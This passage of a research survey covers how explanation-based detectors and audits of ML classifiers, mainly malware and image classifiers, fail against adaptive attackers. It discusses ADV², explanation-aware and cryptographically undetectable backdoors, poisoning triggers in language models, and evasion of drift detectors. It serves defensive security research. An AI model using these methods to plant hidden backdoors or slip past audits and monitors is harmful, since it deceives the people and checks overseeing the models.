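Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) disputed Carlini's conclusion in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They found that AmI's published results depended on tuning an undefined parameter for each attack. At the parameter's default value of 60, AmI caught 19 and 40 percent of images in two patch attacks, while Tao and colleagues had reported 97 and 98 percent. Ma and colleagues also repeated Carlini's attack with the parameter changed to 5, and AmI caught all the images that had previously evaded it.

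This doesn't show that AmI is robust. The attack selected these images to fool AmI at a setting of 60, and the new setting creates a different detector. *Obfuscated Gradients* says that a modified defence needs a new adaptive attack, and Ma and colleagues report none. They also give no false positive rate for the new setting, so it may flag many more genuine photographs.

### Thirteen defences that had already passed adaptive tests

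Researchers responded to these failures by testing more defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the designers had run adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence, and most gave no protection at all.

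The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to choose an inconsistent objective, one that even a perfect search could minimise without producing a successful attack.

Two of the thirteen defences were detectors that, like PASA, add noise to an image and observe the response. One checks whether the noise shifts the classifier's raw scores towards a different class. Its designers reported that it caught 99 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They suggested that an attacker who knew about the detector would look for changes that still worked after noise was added. When Hosseini and colleagues tried this attack, the detector still caught 49 to 88 percent of the images, depending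 on the amount of noise, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

Hosseini and colleagues then made the images imitate the raw scores of ordinary images from the target class, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2 percent of them. Training a new detector on these images raised the rate to 62.7 percent. A new attack aimed at that detector cut it to 1.7 percent. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9 percent.

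This case casts doubt on PASA's own adaptive test, in which its AUC on photographs fell to 0.69. The attacker in that test imitated the original image's raw scores and attributions, which conflicts with getting a wrong label. Imitating ordinary images of the target class, as Hosseini and colleagues did, would avoid this conflict, because those images have the label the attacker wants and usually respond normally to noise.

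### A detector that held up until the attacker had a copy

*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) reported a better result. BoW stands for "bag of words", though the words here are pictures. The classifier has a dictionary of generated pictures, several for each class, and it classifies an image by how closely parts of the image match each picture. A second network compares the image with its best match. If an attack makes the classifier call a shirt a shoe, the best match should be a picture of a shoe, and the second network should detect that it doesn't look like the shirt.

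Nakka and Salzmann first tested an attacker who knew this strategy but didn't have the second network. The detector's AUC was 0.96 on pictures of clothes and 0.97 on both house numbers and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the classifier on 99.95 percent of images, so the detector was catching successful attacks.

In the next test, the attacker had full access to the classifier, the picture generator and the detector. A strong attack evaded the detector on every image in both datasets, handwritten digits and clothes. FGSM evaded it on none of the digits and 2.8 percent of the clothes, so if FGSM had been the only attack tested, the detector would have seemed secure even against an attacker with full access.

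The detector's success against attackers with partial knowledge may come partly from the same kind of conflict as in PASA's test. The attacker had to find an image that the classifier would mislabel but whose matches to the dictionary were close to the original's. The classifier chooses the label from those matches, so the two goals conflict. An attacker who knew only the strategy might have done better with another objective.

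Retraining on new attacks cut the strong attack's success against the detector to 8 percent on images of digits and 27.2 percent on images of clothes. Hosseini and colleagues found that retraining gave no lasting benefit on CIFAR-10 photographs. The two detectors are very different, but Carlini and Wagner found that defences that worked on simple greyscale images often failed on photographs, which is a reason to trust the CIFAR-10 result more.

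### Can a wrong label have an ordinary explanation?

The tests so far mostly concern signals other than attributions, so they don't show whether attributions behave differently. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tests attributions with an attack called ADV². The attack searches for an image that gets a chosen wrong label while its attribution map stays close to a chosen target, usually the original image's map. Its objective has the general form given above, with the difference between the two maps as the second term.

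The test of ADV² used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two classifiers and four explanation methods. The methods were a plain gradient, class activation mapping (CAM, the simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM), a network trained to predict explanation maps, and a method that searches for the most important region. ADV² fooled the classifiers on 96 to 100 percent of images.

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the maps by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights. The average overlap was above 0.5 for all four methods. For the network trained to predict maps, it was 0.93 on one classifier, compared with 0.29 for ordinary PGD images. For the search method, it was 0.65, compared with 0.21 for PGD. On photographs of skin lesions, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four methods.

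Zhang and colleagues also adapted ADV² to evade a second kind of detector, which simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the prediction changes. Smoothing exposed 98.6 and 99.0 percent of the original ADV² images aimed at two of the explanation methods, but only 16.5 and 3.4 percent of the adapted ones. The overlap with the original maps hardly changed, at 0.61 and 0.94, so the attacker could evade the detector while still fooling the classifier and the explanation method.

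"Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire" suggests that the ADV² attack can set a classifier's label and its explanation map separately because the explanation describes only part of what the classifier does. As evidence, the paper reports running the attack with randomly chosen labels and randomly chosen maps. If an attacker can do this, a normal map is weak evidence that the label is right. ADV² doesn't change the classifier, but an attacker who helped train the model could also plant a backdoor that controls its explanations.

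ADV² doesn't prove that every attribution detector will fail. An overlap of 0.65 leaves a difference that a sensitive detector might pick up, and Zhang and colleagues took their standard of 0.5 from object detection, which has nothing to do with security. They also didn't attack SHAP or Integrated Gradients in these tests. Integrated Gradients may be harder to imitate, since Bhusal and colleagues achieved an average overlap of only 43 percent against it.

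Images that deceived one kind of explanation method often failed to deceive another, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using several at once. But the earlier *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of other detectors and found that they were not much harder to evade than the individual detectors. An attacker can target several detectors at once by adding a term for each to the attack's objective. This may work less well against a set of explanation methods, because changes that deceive one may be more likely to interfere with deceiving another.

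Another option is to average attributions over noisy copies of the input, which makes them more stable. Gan and colleagues report that this also helps against attacks on explanations, including adaptive attacks.

### The trace that attributions must leave

The best argument for attribution detectors starts from completeness, the property that attributions sum to the model's output. When this holds, any attack that changes the output must also change the attributions. For example, if a file's malicious score falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the absolute changes in its attributions must add up to at least 0.80.

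Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved a version of this for classifiers with a raw score for each class. Let x be a clean input with label y, and x′ an altered version with the wrong label y′. Write f_c for the raw score of class c, and I(x, c) for the list of attributions that explains it. They measure the average change in the explanations of the two classes:

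D = ½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ )

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. They proved that every successful attack has

D ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_y′(x) )

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The absolute changes in a list of attributions add up to at least the change in their total. By completeness, that total is the class's raw score.
2. D is therefore at least half of [f_y(x) − f_y(x′)] + [f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x)], which is the drop in the right class's score plus the rise in the wrong class's score.
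3. The altered input gets the label y′, so f_y′(x′) is at least as large as f_y(x′). Dropping these two terms can only make the sum smaller, and half of f_y(x) − f_y′(x) remains.

For a malicious flow with raw scores of 3.0 for "malicious" and −1.0 for "benign", D must be at least 2.0. This minimum depends only on how confident the classifier was about the clean input, so the attacker can't get below it by making larger alterations.

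Boopathy and colleagues checked this with image attacks that tried to fool the classifier while changing the explanations as little as possible. Attackers who could alter the image more found it easier to hide the change under other measures, such as the change in the explanation of a single class, but the change stayed large under D. When an attack kept the explanation of the true class almost intact, the explanation of the wrong class still changed a great deal. This may partly explain why ADV² succeeded, since CAM also satisfies completeness but Zhang and colleagues compared only one map per image.

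The result is less useful to a detector than it seems because D, like Maseno and colleagues' drift measure, requires the clean original of the altered input. A defender can compare the file's attributions only with those of other files, and completeness doesn't guarantee that these will differ. If an evasive file and an ordinary harmless program both score 0.10, their attributions have the same total.

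A detector might still catch an evasive file by its signs of malware, if strong evidence for malware has to be cancelled by strong evidence against it. But the weight a model gives one feature can depend on the file's other features. For example, many legitimate installers are packed, so if an attacker makes a file resemble an installer, the model may give "packed" a much smaller attribution than before, leaving no large scores to cancel.

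Attackers can also spread the change across many features. Suppose it totals 0.80 in a classifier with 39 features. The sum of the squared changes is 0.64 if the whole change falls on one feature, but only about 0.016 if it is divided equally among all 39. A detector based on squared error would therefore be much less likely to catch the second case, although the absolute changes add up to 0.80 in both. Attackers who edit real traffic may not be able to divide the change so evenly, but completeness doesn't prevent it.

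The result is more useful during training, when the defender has the clean originals. Boopathy and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep the explanations of altered images close to those of the originals. They report that this made the classifiers harder to fool, particularly when the attacker could make large changes.

### Which detectors have faced an informed attacker

The table covers the main defences described so far, along with AmI and the bag-of-words detector. For a digital image, the pixels are both the features and the real input, so the difference between feature space and problem space hardly matters.

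| Defence | Who tested it adaptively | Data | Where the attacker made changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | Carlini | Faces | Pixels | Detection fell to 0% |
| Bag-of-words detector | Its designers | Digits, clothes, house numbers, CIFAR-10 | Pixels | AUC of at least 0.96 with partial knowledge, complete evasion with full access |
| PASA | Its designers | CIFAR-10 only | Pixels | AUC fell to 0.69 |
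| SentiNet | Its designers, in part | Photographs | Pixels | Noise inside a patch changed the heatmap only near the patch |
| SHAP signatures (Fidel and colleagues) | Nobody named here | – | – | – |
| Attribution masking (Jha and colleagues) | Nobody named here | – | – | – |
| SHAP autoencoder (Sharma and colleagues) | Not its designers | – | – | – |
| NeuroTrace | Not its designers | – | – | – |
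| Isolation forest on influential features | Severi and colleagues (2020), Utomo and colleagues | Malware | Feature space | Found 3.4% or less of files with blended triggers |
| Filter that adds clusters by loss | Severi and colleagues (2024) described an attack but did not run it | – | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse, adapted for malware | *Jigsaw Puzzle* | Android apps | Feature space | Could not tell poisoned models from clean ones |

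All the malware tests in the table concern backdoors. For evasive malware and traffic, the designers' own results, including those from 2025 and 2026, don't cover attackers who know the detector. Utomo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a current adaptive test, because they compared triggers by effectiveness and by how many poisoned files a known filter could find.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* also comes closer to problem space than the table suggests, because some of its triggers came from real app code. None of these tests of attribution-based detectors for evasive inputs required the attacker to produce a working program or a real traffic recording.

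It is hard to predict how such an attacker would do, because security data differs from images in ways that could help either side. Malware authors can change only some features directly, and the program still has to run, so they may not have enough freedom to both fool the classifier and produce a normal signature. But a malicious file doesn't have to look unchanged to a person. Several of the image defences forced attackers to make larger changes, which is a partial success when the changes might become visible. Larger changes may hinder malware authors less, because they can add a lot of material to a file as long as it still works.

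Many malware classifiers are built from decision trees, which have no usable gradients, so standard gradient-based attacks don't apply to them or to their TreeSHAP explanations. This gives limited protection, because attackers can use methods that only observe a model's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks sometimes worked better than gradient-based ones on defences that were hard to differentiate. One of the thirteen defences they tested was designed to hide its gradients, and it also failed.

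An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts they get. A malware author with a copy of the product can test thousands of versions of a file offline, as Carlini did with images, and release only one that passes. Someone attacking a network whose detector runs only on the defender's machines has to send each attempt as real traffic, and every failure may raise an alarm. The same detector could therefore be much more useful on a private network than in a product that anyone can buy. Evaluators should state which situation they are testing, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how many working attacks pass both the classifier and the detector at a realistic false positive rate.

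## When the attacker trained the model

Most of the attackers described so far could alter inputs or plant training data but did not train the classifier. A dishonest supplier who does has more power, because every attribution is computed from the supplier's model. In one study, backdoors designed to disguise their effect on explanations cut an explanation-based detector's accuracy from almost 100 percent to 65 percent or less, where guessing would give 50 percent. For some simple kinds of model, researchers have proved that no efficient test can find a well-made backdoor if certain cryptographic problems are hard. Defenders therefore need something the supplier didn't control, such as trusted data or a second model.

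### How a trainer can hide a trigger

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions, but the trainer can influence how that total is divided. Suppose a trigger lowers the toy malware classifier's score for an unsigned, packed file from 0.90 to 0.10. The Shapley values also depend on the scores the model gives when some features are absent, and the trainer can shape those too:

| Other features present | Score without trigger | With trigger, ordinary backdoor | With trigger, disguised backdoor |
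|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "Unsigned" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "Packed" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the ordinary version, the trigger's Shapley value is −0.35, while "unsigned" gets 0.15 and "packed" gets 0.20. (Earlier examples used −0.80 for the trigger, on the assumption that the other two attributions stayed the same.) In the disguised version, the trigger gets exactly 0, "unsigned" gets −0.05 and "packed" gets 0.05. Both sets sum to zero, as completeness requires, and both models classify the file as harmless.

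The disguised model behaves strangely on some files. It gives a score of 0.90 to a signed, unpacked file with the trigger. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test such a file.

### Explanation-aware backdoors

In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) planted neural network backdoors that control both the label and the explanation. They trained an existing image classifier further to produce a chosen label and explanation on images with the trigger, and to keep its usual labels and explanations on images without it.

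They tested three versions of the attack. In the simplest, the trigger leaves the label unchanged and replaces the explanation with a shape the attacker chose. In a "red herring" attack, the trigger changes the label and the explanation points to something irrelevant. In a "full disguise" attack, the trigger changes the label but the explanation stays the same as the one for the untouched image.

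Each version worked against three explainers: plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network's layers. Some explanations were harder to control than others. In the full-disguise tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the trigger covered 1.6 percent of the image and changed the label to the attacker's choice at least 99.8 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images was 90.9 to 91.9 percent, compared with 91.9 percent before the attack.

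Plain gradients were the hardest to disguise. The average squared difference from the original explanation was 0.61, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.12 for the third method. The difference for plain gradients was 0.39 even without the trigger, so the attack had also changed the explanations for ordinary images. A defender with a copy of the original model might notice this, but a customer usually doesn't have one.

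Noppel and colleagues then tried full disguise against two defences, SentiNet and Februus. SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to cut out a suspicious region and pastes it onto other images. Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content.

| Result | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and SentiNet's region | 71% | under 1% |
| Accuracy at telling triggered images from clean ones, using SentiNet's measurements | 99–100% | 56–65% |
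| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

Both defences failed because Grad-CAM no longer highlighted the trigger. SentiNet therefore tested the wrong part of the image, and Februus left the trigger in place.

### A red herring in malware detection

Noppel and colleagues also attacked a neural network that classifies Android apps, using a dataset of 129,728 apps. They chose a red herring over full disguise because analysts would be suspicious if an app was classified as harmless but the explanation listed malware features. The trigger was a set of features that an attacker can add without affecting how the app runs, and the target explanation was a list of ten features common in harmless apps.

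All the malware carrying the trigger got past the backdoored model. On average, 99.9 percent of the ten most influential features in its explanations were ones the attackers had chosen. An analyst who looked only at those ten features would see an app classified as harmless, with an ordinary explanation. On apps without the trigger, the model's F1 score was 0.672, compared with 0.679 for the original.

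This test used only plain gradients, which don't satisfy completeness, so it doesn't show whether the same attack works on SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The red herring also gave almost every triggered app the same top ten features in its explanation. A defender might notice this by comparing explanations across many files, though the study didn't test that. An attacker could respond by using several triggers, each with its own target explanation, a method that worked in the study's image tests.

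The attack also requires control over training. Someone who can only submit files to a malware feed doesn't have that control, and whether poisoned data alone could produce such a backdoor is still an open question, according to Noppel and Wressnegger's review *SoK* (2024).

### When explanations can still serve as a defence

Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that explanations can be an effective defence if attackers can't mislead them, but that current methods don't meet this condition. It is also hard to say exactly what a method would have to guarantee. A common requirement is that similar inputs get similar explanations:

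if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between two inputs or two explanations, φ(x) is the explanation of input x, and δ and ε are fixed limits. This condition prevents an attacker from rearranging an explanation with a small change to the input, but it helps an attacker who wants to change the label and keep the old explanation, as in ADV² and full disguise.

A defender could instead require the explanation to change substantially whenever the label does. That would expose an attacker who keeps the old explanation, but it would help one who wants the explanation to change as much as possible. Noppel and Wressnegger note that a defender may not be able to meet the requirements for all attackers at once.

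The few existing guarantees are narrow. In networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, a defender can calculate a region around an input where the gradient, and therefore a plain gradient explanation, stays constant. Another method applies to explanations averaged over noisy copies of an input. It guarantees, with high probability, a minimum overlap between the most important features before and after a small change to the input.

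Both guarantees take the model as given. If a dishonest supplier trained it, the explanation may be perfectly stable and still misleading.

Noppel and Wressnegger describe one technique as effective against manipulated models because it depends only on data. The technique keeps only the part of an explanation that follows the directions in which real data vary. The defender would need trusted data, and if the trigger's features never vary in that data, the technique might discard the trigger's attribution and hide the backdoor.

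### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any test could reliably find a backdoor planted by the trainer. In their definition, the trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's label for any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

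They proved two kinds of result:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | The model's answers to chosen inputs | The complete model and its training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models and ReLU networks with one random hidden layer |
| Assumption | Digital signatures are secure | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU networks) |

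The black-box backdoor secretly checks for a valid digital signature in the fine details of the input. Without the key, finding an input that activates the backdoor would mean forging a signature. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

The white-box backdoor is more surprising because the dishonest trainer uses the correct data and follows the training procedure exactly. A random Fourier feature model computes many random features from each input and learns only how much weight to give each one. The trainer draws the "random" numbers for these features from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem, a problem about regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the ReLU networks, it would require finding a small group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

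The white-box result also rules out attribution-based audits of these models. Attributions are computed from the model, so an efficient audit that used them to recognise the backdoor would also solve the underlying mathematical problem.

### Why practical backdoors may still be detectable

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors can exist, but many real ones may be much easier to find. They suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can expose them.

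The white-box proof covers only two simple kinds of model, not deep neural networks or decision-tree models such as LightGBM. The black-box proof covers every classifier, but it assumes the tester can only query the model, so someone who inspects the weights might still find the signature check.

The definition also applies to a tester who has the model but no triggered inputs. A detector that checks files as they arrive may receive a triggered file and detect something odd about it. The signature backdoor might also be hard to use in malware detection, because the attacker would have to build a working file whose extracted features contain exactly the right small changes.

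Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that some poisoning attacks can't hide their trigger rule in this way. The rule decides which inputs count as triggered, and the proof applies when information about it reaches the model only through the labels of the training data. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs into a model that recognises new triggered inputs.
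2. The procedure is therefore itself a method for learning the trigger rule from examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as well.

If the backdoor works on 95 percent of triggered inputs and activates by mistake on 2 percent of other inputs, the defender's copy has the same error rates. If a rule were too hard for the defender to learn from such examples, the attacker would also be unable to plant it.

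Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models recognised triggered inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. Under a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither side did better than chance.

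The defender's main problem is getting the examples. In another test, the trigger was a set of words or other strings that all had to be present. Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method to generate likely examples. The defender usually succeeded when the trigger had up to eight strings, but mostly failed when it had ten. A company with no idea what the trigger looks like could have even more trouble.

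The proof also doesn't seem to cover the clean-label attacks typical of malware feeds, because those attackers pass information to the model by choosing which files to plant. It doesn't cover a supplier who changes the weights or the random numbers directly, either. Kaneko cites a 2025 result by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues about a defender who must flag triggered inputs as they arrive when the attacker has chosen the whole function. The defender can succeed if the class of functions is efficiently learnable but, under a strong cryptographic assumption, can't for general circuits of reasonable size.

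### What a customer can do

A defender's options depend on what the supplier hands over:

| What the defender receives | Retrain on trusted data | Compare with a second model | Use several explainers | Check provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, data and training procedure | Yes, after checking the data | Yes | Yes | Can repeat or verify the training |
| Finished model only | Needs its own data | Needs another source | Yes | Can check who released the file |
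| Online access only | Needs its own data | Needs another source | Only explainers that use the model's answers | Must mostly trust the supplier |

Training a model from scratch on trusted data removes the supplier's influence completely. But malware classifiers need a huge number of labelled files, and the company may have used a supplier to avoid gathering them.

Training the supplied model a little further takes less computation but is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive further training, and leave open whether their white-box backdoors can. PBP weakens ordinary backdoors in malware classifiers without finding the trigger. Fine-pruning alternates between removing parts of the network and training it on clean data. Noppel and Wressnegger expect it to remove explanation-aware backdoors too, but they cite no test. *Revealing Vulnerabilities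 of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that uses batch normalisation and is designed for explanation-aware backdoors.

Adding noise to each input may stop a backdoor without retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this defence. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger ones. When Noppel and colleagues added noise to images, accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack kept working until about 2.5.

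A second model can expose a backdoor by labeling a file differently, even if the first model's explanation looks normal. The Android test provides indirect evidence. The original model caught 70 percent of the malware carrying the trigger and the backdoored model caught none, so comparing their labels would have flagged most of this malware. However, the backdoored model was a modified copy of the original, and an independent model would disagree with it more often on ordinary files. Two models that are each 97 percent accurate and make independent errors disagree on about 58,000 of every million files. Comparing labels also misses triggers that cause clean models to make the same mistake.

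If the supplier started from a public model, the defender can compare the two models' weights as well. An earlier version of the 2023 study, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), notes that explanation-aware backdoors changed the weights more than ordinary backdoors did. It suggests this only as a lead for future detectors, since a large change doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

Using several explainers works against an attacker who prepared for only one. When Noppel and colleagues trained a model to show a false explanation under plain gradients, the average squared difference from the attacker's target was 0.12 for that explainer but 1.52 for Grad-CAM. When they trained a model against all three explainers, the difference was 0.05 or less for each. Averaging gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image weakened the attack slightly, but training the model against the averaged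 explanations restored it.

Noppel and colleagues argue that attackers can't know which explainer a defender will use and that preparing for every one would probably take too much computation. Defenders who use a few popular explainers are less protected, because an attacker can guess which ones to target.

A valid digital signature shows who released a model file and that nobody has replaced it since, but a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The customer would also have to provide the random numbers used in training or help generate them, because a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The method also works best when the customer already knows which procedure to use,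 so it gives less protection to a company that hired the supplier for its expertise.

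## Telling deliberate manipulation from ordinary change in the data

A new version of an ordinary program can differ from past data as much as malware altered to evade detection. Detectors that measure this difference can flag both, but they can't distinguish them. In one experiment, adding noise separated the two on average, but only when the attacker didn't know about the test. The problem is most serious when defenders retrain, because an attacker can hide poison among the unfamiliar samples that a classifier most needs to learn from.

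### Why data changes when nobody attacks the model

Harmless software changes when developers release new versions or switch compilers. Network traffic changes with the time of day and with the applications people install. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new application whose harmless traffic a classifier mistakes for an attack. Malware changes because its developers write new families and revise old ones.

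In malware, ordinary change and manipulation are not clearly distinct. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, then revise them until no scanner detects them. These revisions may fool a particular company's classifier even if the developers never targeted it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that the drift an attacker creates depends on the classifier they are probing. Ordinary drift would have happened whichever classifier the defender used.

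A defender might receive two new files. One is an updated accounting program, built with a different compiler and signed with a new certificate. The other is malware whose author has added imports and data until the classifier labels it harmless. Both combine features in ways the training data doesn't, so a detector that measures distance from that data should flag both. The defender still has to tell them apart, because they need to train on the first file and block the second.

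### How CADE finds unfamiliar samples

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a widely used reference point for this kind of detector. CADE trains an autoencoder to compress each sample into a few numbers, and uses the class labels to keep the classes apart in the compressed space. It minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ [ (1 − y) d² + y max(0, m − d)² ]

The first term is the error in rebuilding sample x as x̂. In the second, d is the distance between two compressed samples, and y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. With m = 10, two samples at a distance of 4 add a penalty of 16 if they share a class and 36 if they don't. Samples from different classes add no penalty once they are at least 10 apart.

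CADE then finds the centre of each class and measures how far a new sample is from it. The score for class i is

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ

Here dᵢ is the new sample's distance from the centre of class i, d̃ᵢ is the median distance for training samples in that class, and MADᵢ measures how much those distances vary. CADE flags a sample if its score is above 3.5 for every class.

Suppose the median distance is 1.0 in both the harmless and the malicious class, and the MADs are 0.2 and 0.4. These invented distances give the two files the same overall score:

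| | Distance from harmless centre | Score | Distance from malicious centre | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounting program | 2.2 | 6 | 5.0 | 10 | 6 |
| Altered malware | 2.4 | 7 | 3.4 | 6 | 6 |

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested the drift detector CADE on eight families of Android malware, leaving each family out of training in turn and checking whether CADE flagged it. Its average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an older drift detector, and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. CADE also scored 0.96 on network attacks. After training on 10 families of Windows malware from a security company, it detected 153 of 160 new families.

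Most false alarms in the Windows test came from new variants of known families, which counted as errors only because the test defined drift as a new family. An analyst might well want to see them. The tests contained no files altered to evade CADE, and Yang, Guo and colleagues assumed that the training data had not been poisoned. Their results are therefore good evidence that CADE finds unfamiliar malware, but not that it can recognise manipulation.

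Training on even a few unfamiliar samples can help a classifier considerably. In one experiment, an Android classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on its training data but only 0.70 on a somewhat newer collection of apps. Adding 150 correctly labeled samples chosen by CADE raised the score to 0.92, while adding 150 chosen by Transcend raised it to 0.76.

### Explaining a distance instead of a decision

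A feature attribution explains why the classifier gave a file its label. CADE's explanations list the features that make a file unlike its nearest class. For the accounting program, an attribution might show that a valid signature led the classifier to label it harmless, while CADE might list the new compiler's header values, which may not have affected the label.

To find these features, CADE takes the training sample closest to the centre of the nearest class and copies some of its feature values into the unfamiliar sample. It searches for a small set of features that, when replaced this way, move the unfamiliar sample as close to the centre as possible.

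Yang, Guo and colleagues first tried methods that look for features that would move the sample across the detector's boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. These methods had trouble because unfamiliar samples can be very far from the boundary. If no small set of changes gets a sample across, the search learns nothing about which features matter. Measuring distance avoids this, since a change can bring the sample closer without crossing anything:

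| Average distance from the nearest class | FakeDoc (Android malware) | Infiltration (network attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 5.36 | 11.72 |
| After replacing features chosen by the boundary method | 3.96 | 6.18 |
| After replacing features chosen by CADE | 0.07 | 2.35 |

This comparison favours CADE because it chooses features specifically to reduce the distance. CADE's changes also moved 97.6 percent of the FakeDoc samples across the boundary, but only 1.4 percent of the network samples. The comparison did not include SHAP or LIME.

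The explanations did make sense to people. For one FakeDoc app, CADE picked out 42 features, many involving permission to read and send text messages, which fits because FakeDoc is known for signing victims up to paid text-message services. An analyst could also use such a list to look for manipulation, for instance by checking whether an attacker could easily change nearly all of its features. Yang, Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

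### Using noise to separate drift from backdoors

Yudin and colleagues tried to distinguish malware carrying a backdoor trigger from ordinary new samples. They assumed that an attacker had already planted the backdoor in the classifier, which was now receiving both kinds of sample. Adding noise should damage the trigger in malware and so change the classifier's decision. It should have less effect on decisions about new but unmanipulated samples, and least on decisions about familiar ones.

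Their test uses SHAP to find the most important features, then replaces k of them with values from a random training sample. It repeats this many times and averages the classifier's raw score for "malicious". If the score is z₀ without noise and averages z̄ₖ with it, the change is

100 × |z̄ₖ − z₀| / |z₀| percent

For example, if noise moves the raw score of triggered malware from −2.0 to 2.5, the change is 225 percent. The measure is unstable when the original score, z₀, is near zero, because even a tiny change is then a large percentage.

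In the network test, the classifier read the bytes of each traffic session as a small image. Yudin and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the harmless training samples and left one application or botnet out of training to represent drift. With Gmail left out and 100 bytes replaced, they found these average changes:

| Kind of sample | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| Triggered | about 225% |
| Gmail (unfamiliar but harmless) | about 150% |
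| Familiar and clean | 25–75% |

These averages differ clearly, but a detector has to judge samples one at a time. Across their eight poisoned models, the best threshold was about 140 to 160 percent. That is close to the average for Gmail, so a detector using it might flag a large share of ordinary Gmail traffic. When they left out Tinba, a botnet, its samples looked no different from familiar ones. That is good if the aim is only to catch triggers, but it means the test isn't a reliable way to find drift.

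The test on Android apps used 152,188 samples and treated small malware families as drift. Triggered samples again changed most as the noise increased, followed by unfamiliar malware. Yudin and colleagues report this as a trend and give no detection or false positive rates.

They then tested detectors designed for only one of the two problems. DUBIOUS, which looks for triggered inputs, caught 96 percent of them in the botnet data but had an overall error rate of 32 percent, mostly from false alarms. On Gmail traffic that the classifier hadn't seen in training, the error rate rose to 72 percent, worse than random guessing. CADE, which looks for drift, mixed triggered apps with drifting ones in its compressed space, so distance could not separate them. The evidence against CADE is weaker because it is a plot of that space, not a measured error rate.

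Yudin and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the noise. Such an attacker could try to design a trigger that still works after losing some of its features. Blended triggers had been the hardest kind to find in training data, but only one of the eight network models and none of the Android models had one. The test began to work well when it replaced about as many bytes as the trigger contained, and a real defender wouldn't know that number.

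### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attackers who had to get past both a neural network classifier and a drift detector in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The defender's analysts inspected the 500 samples from one month that the drift detector ranked as most unfamiliar, and blocked any malware among them. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector ranked it outside the top 500.

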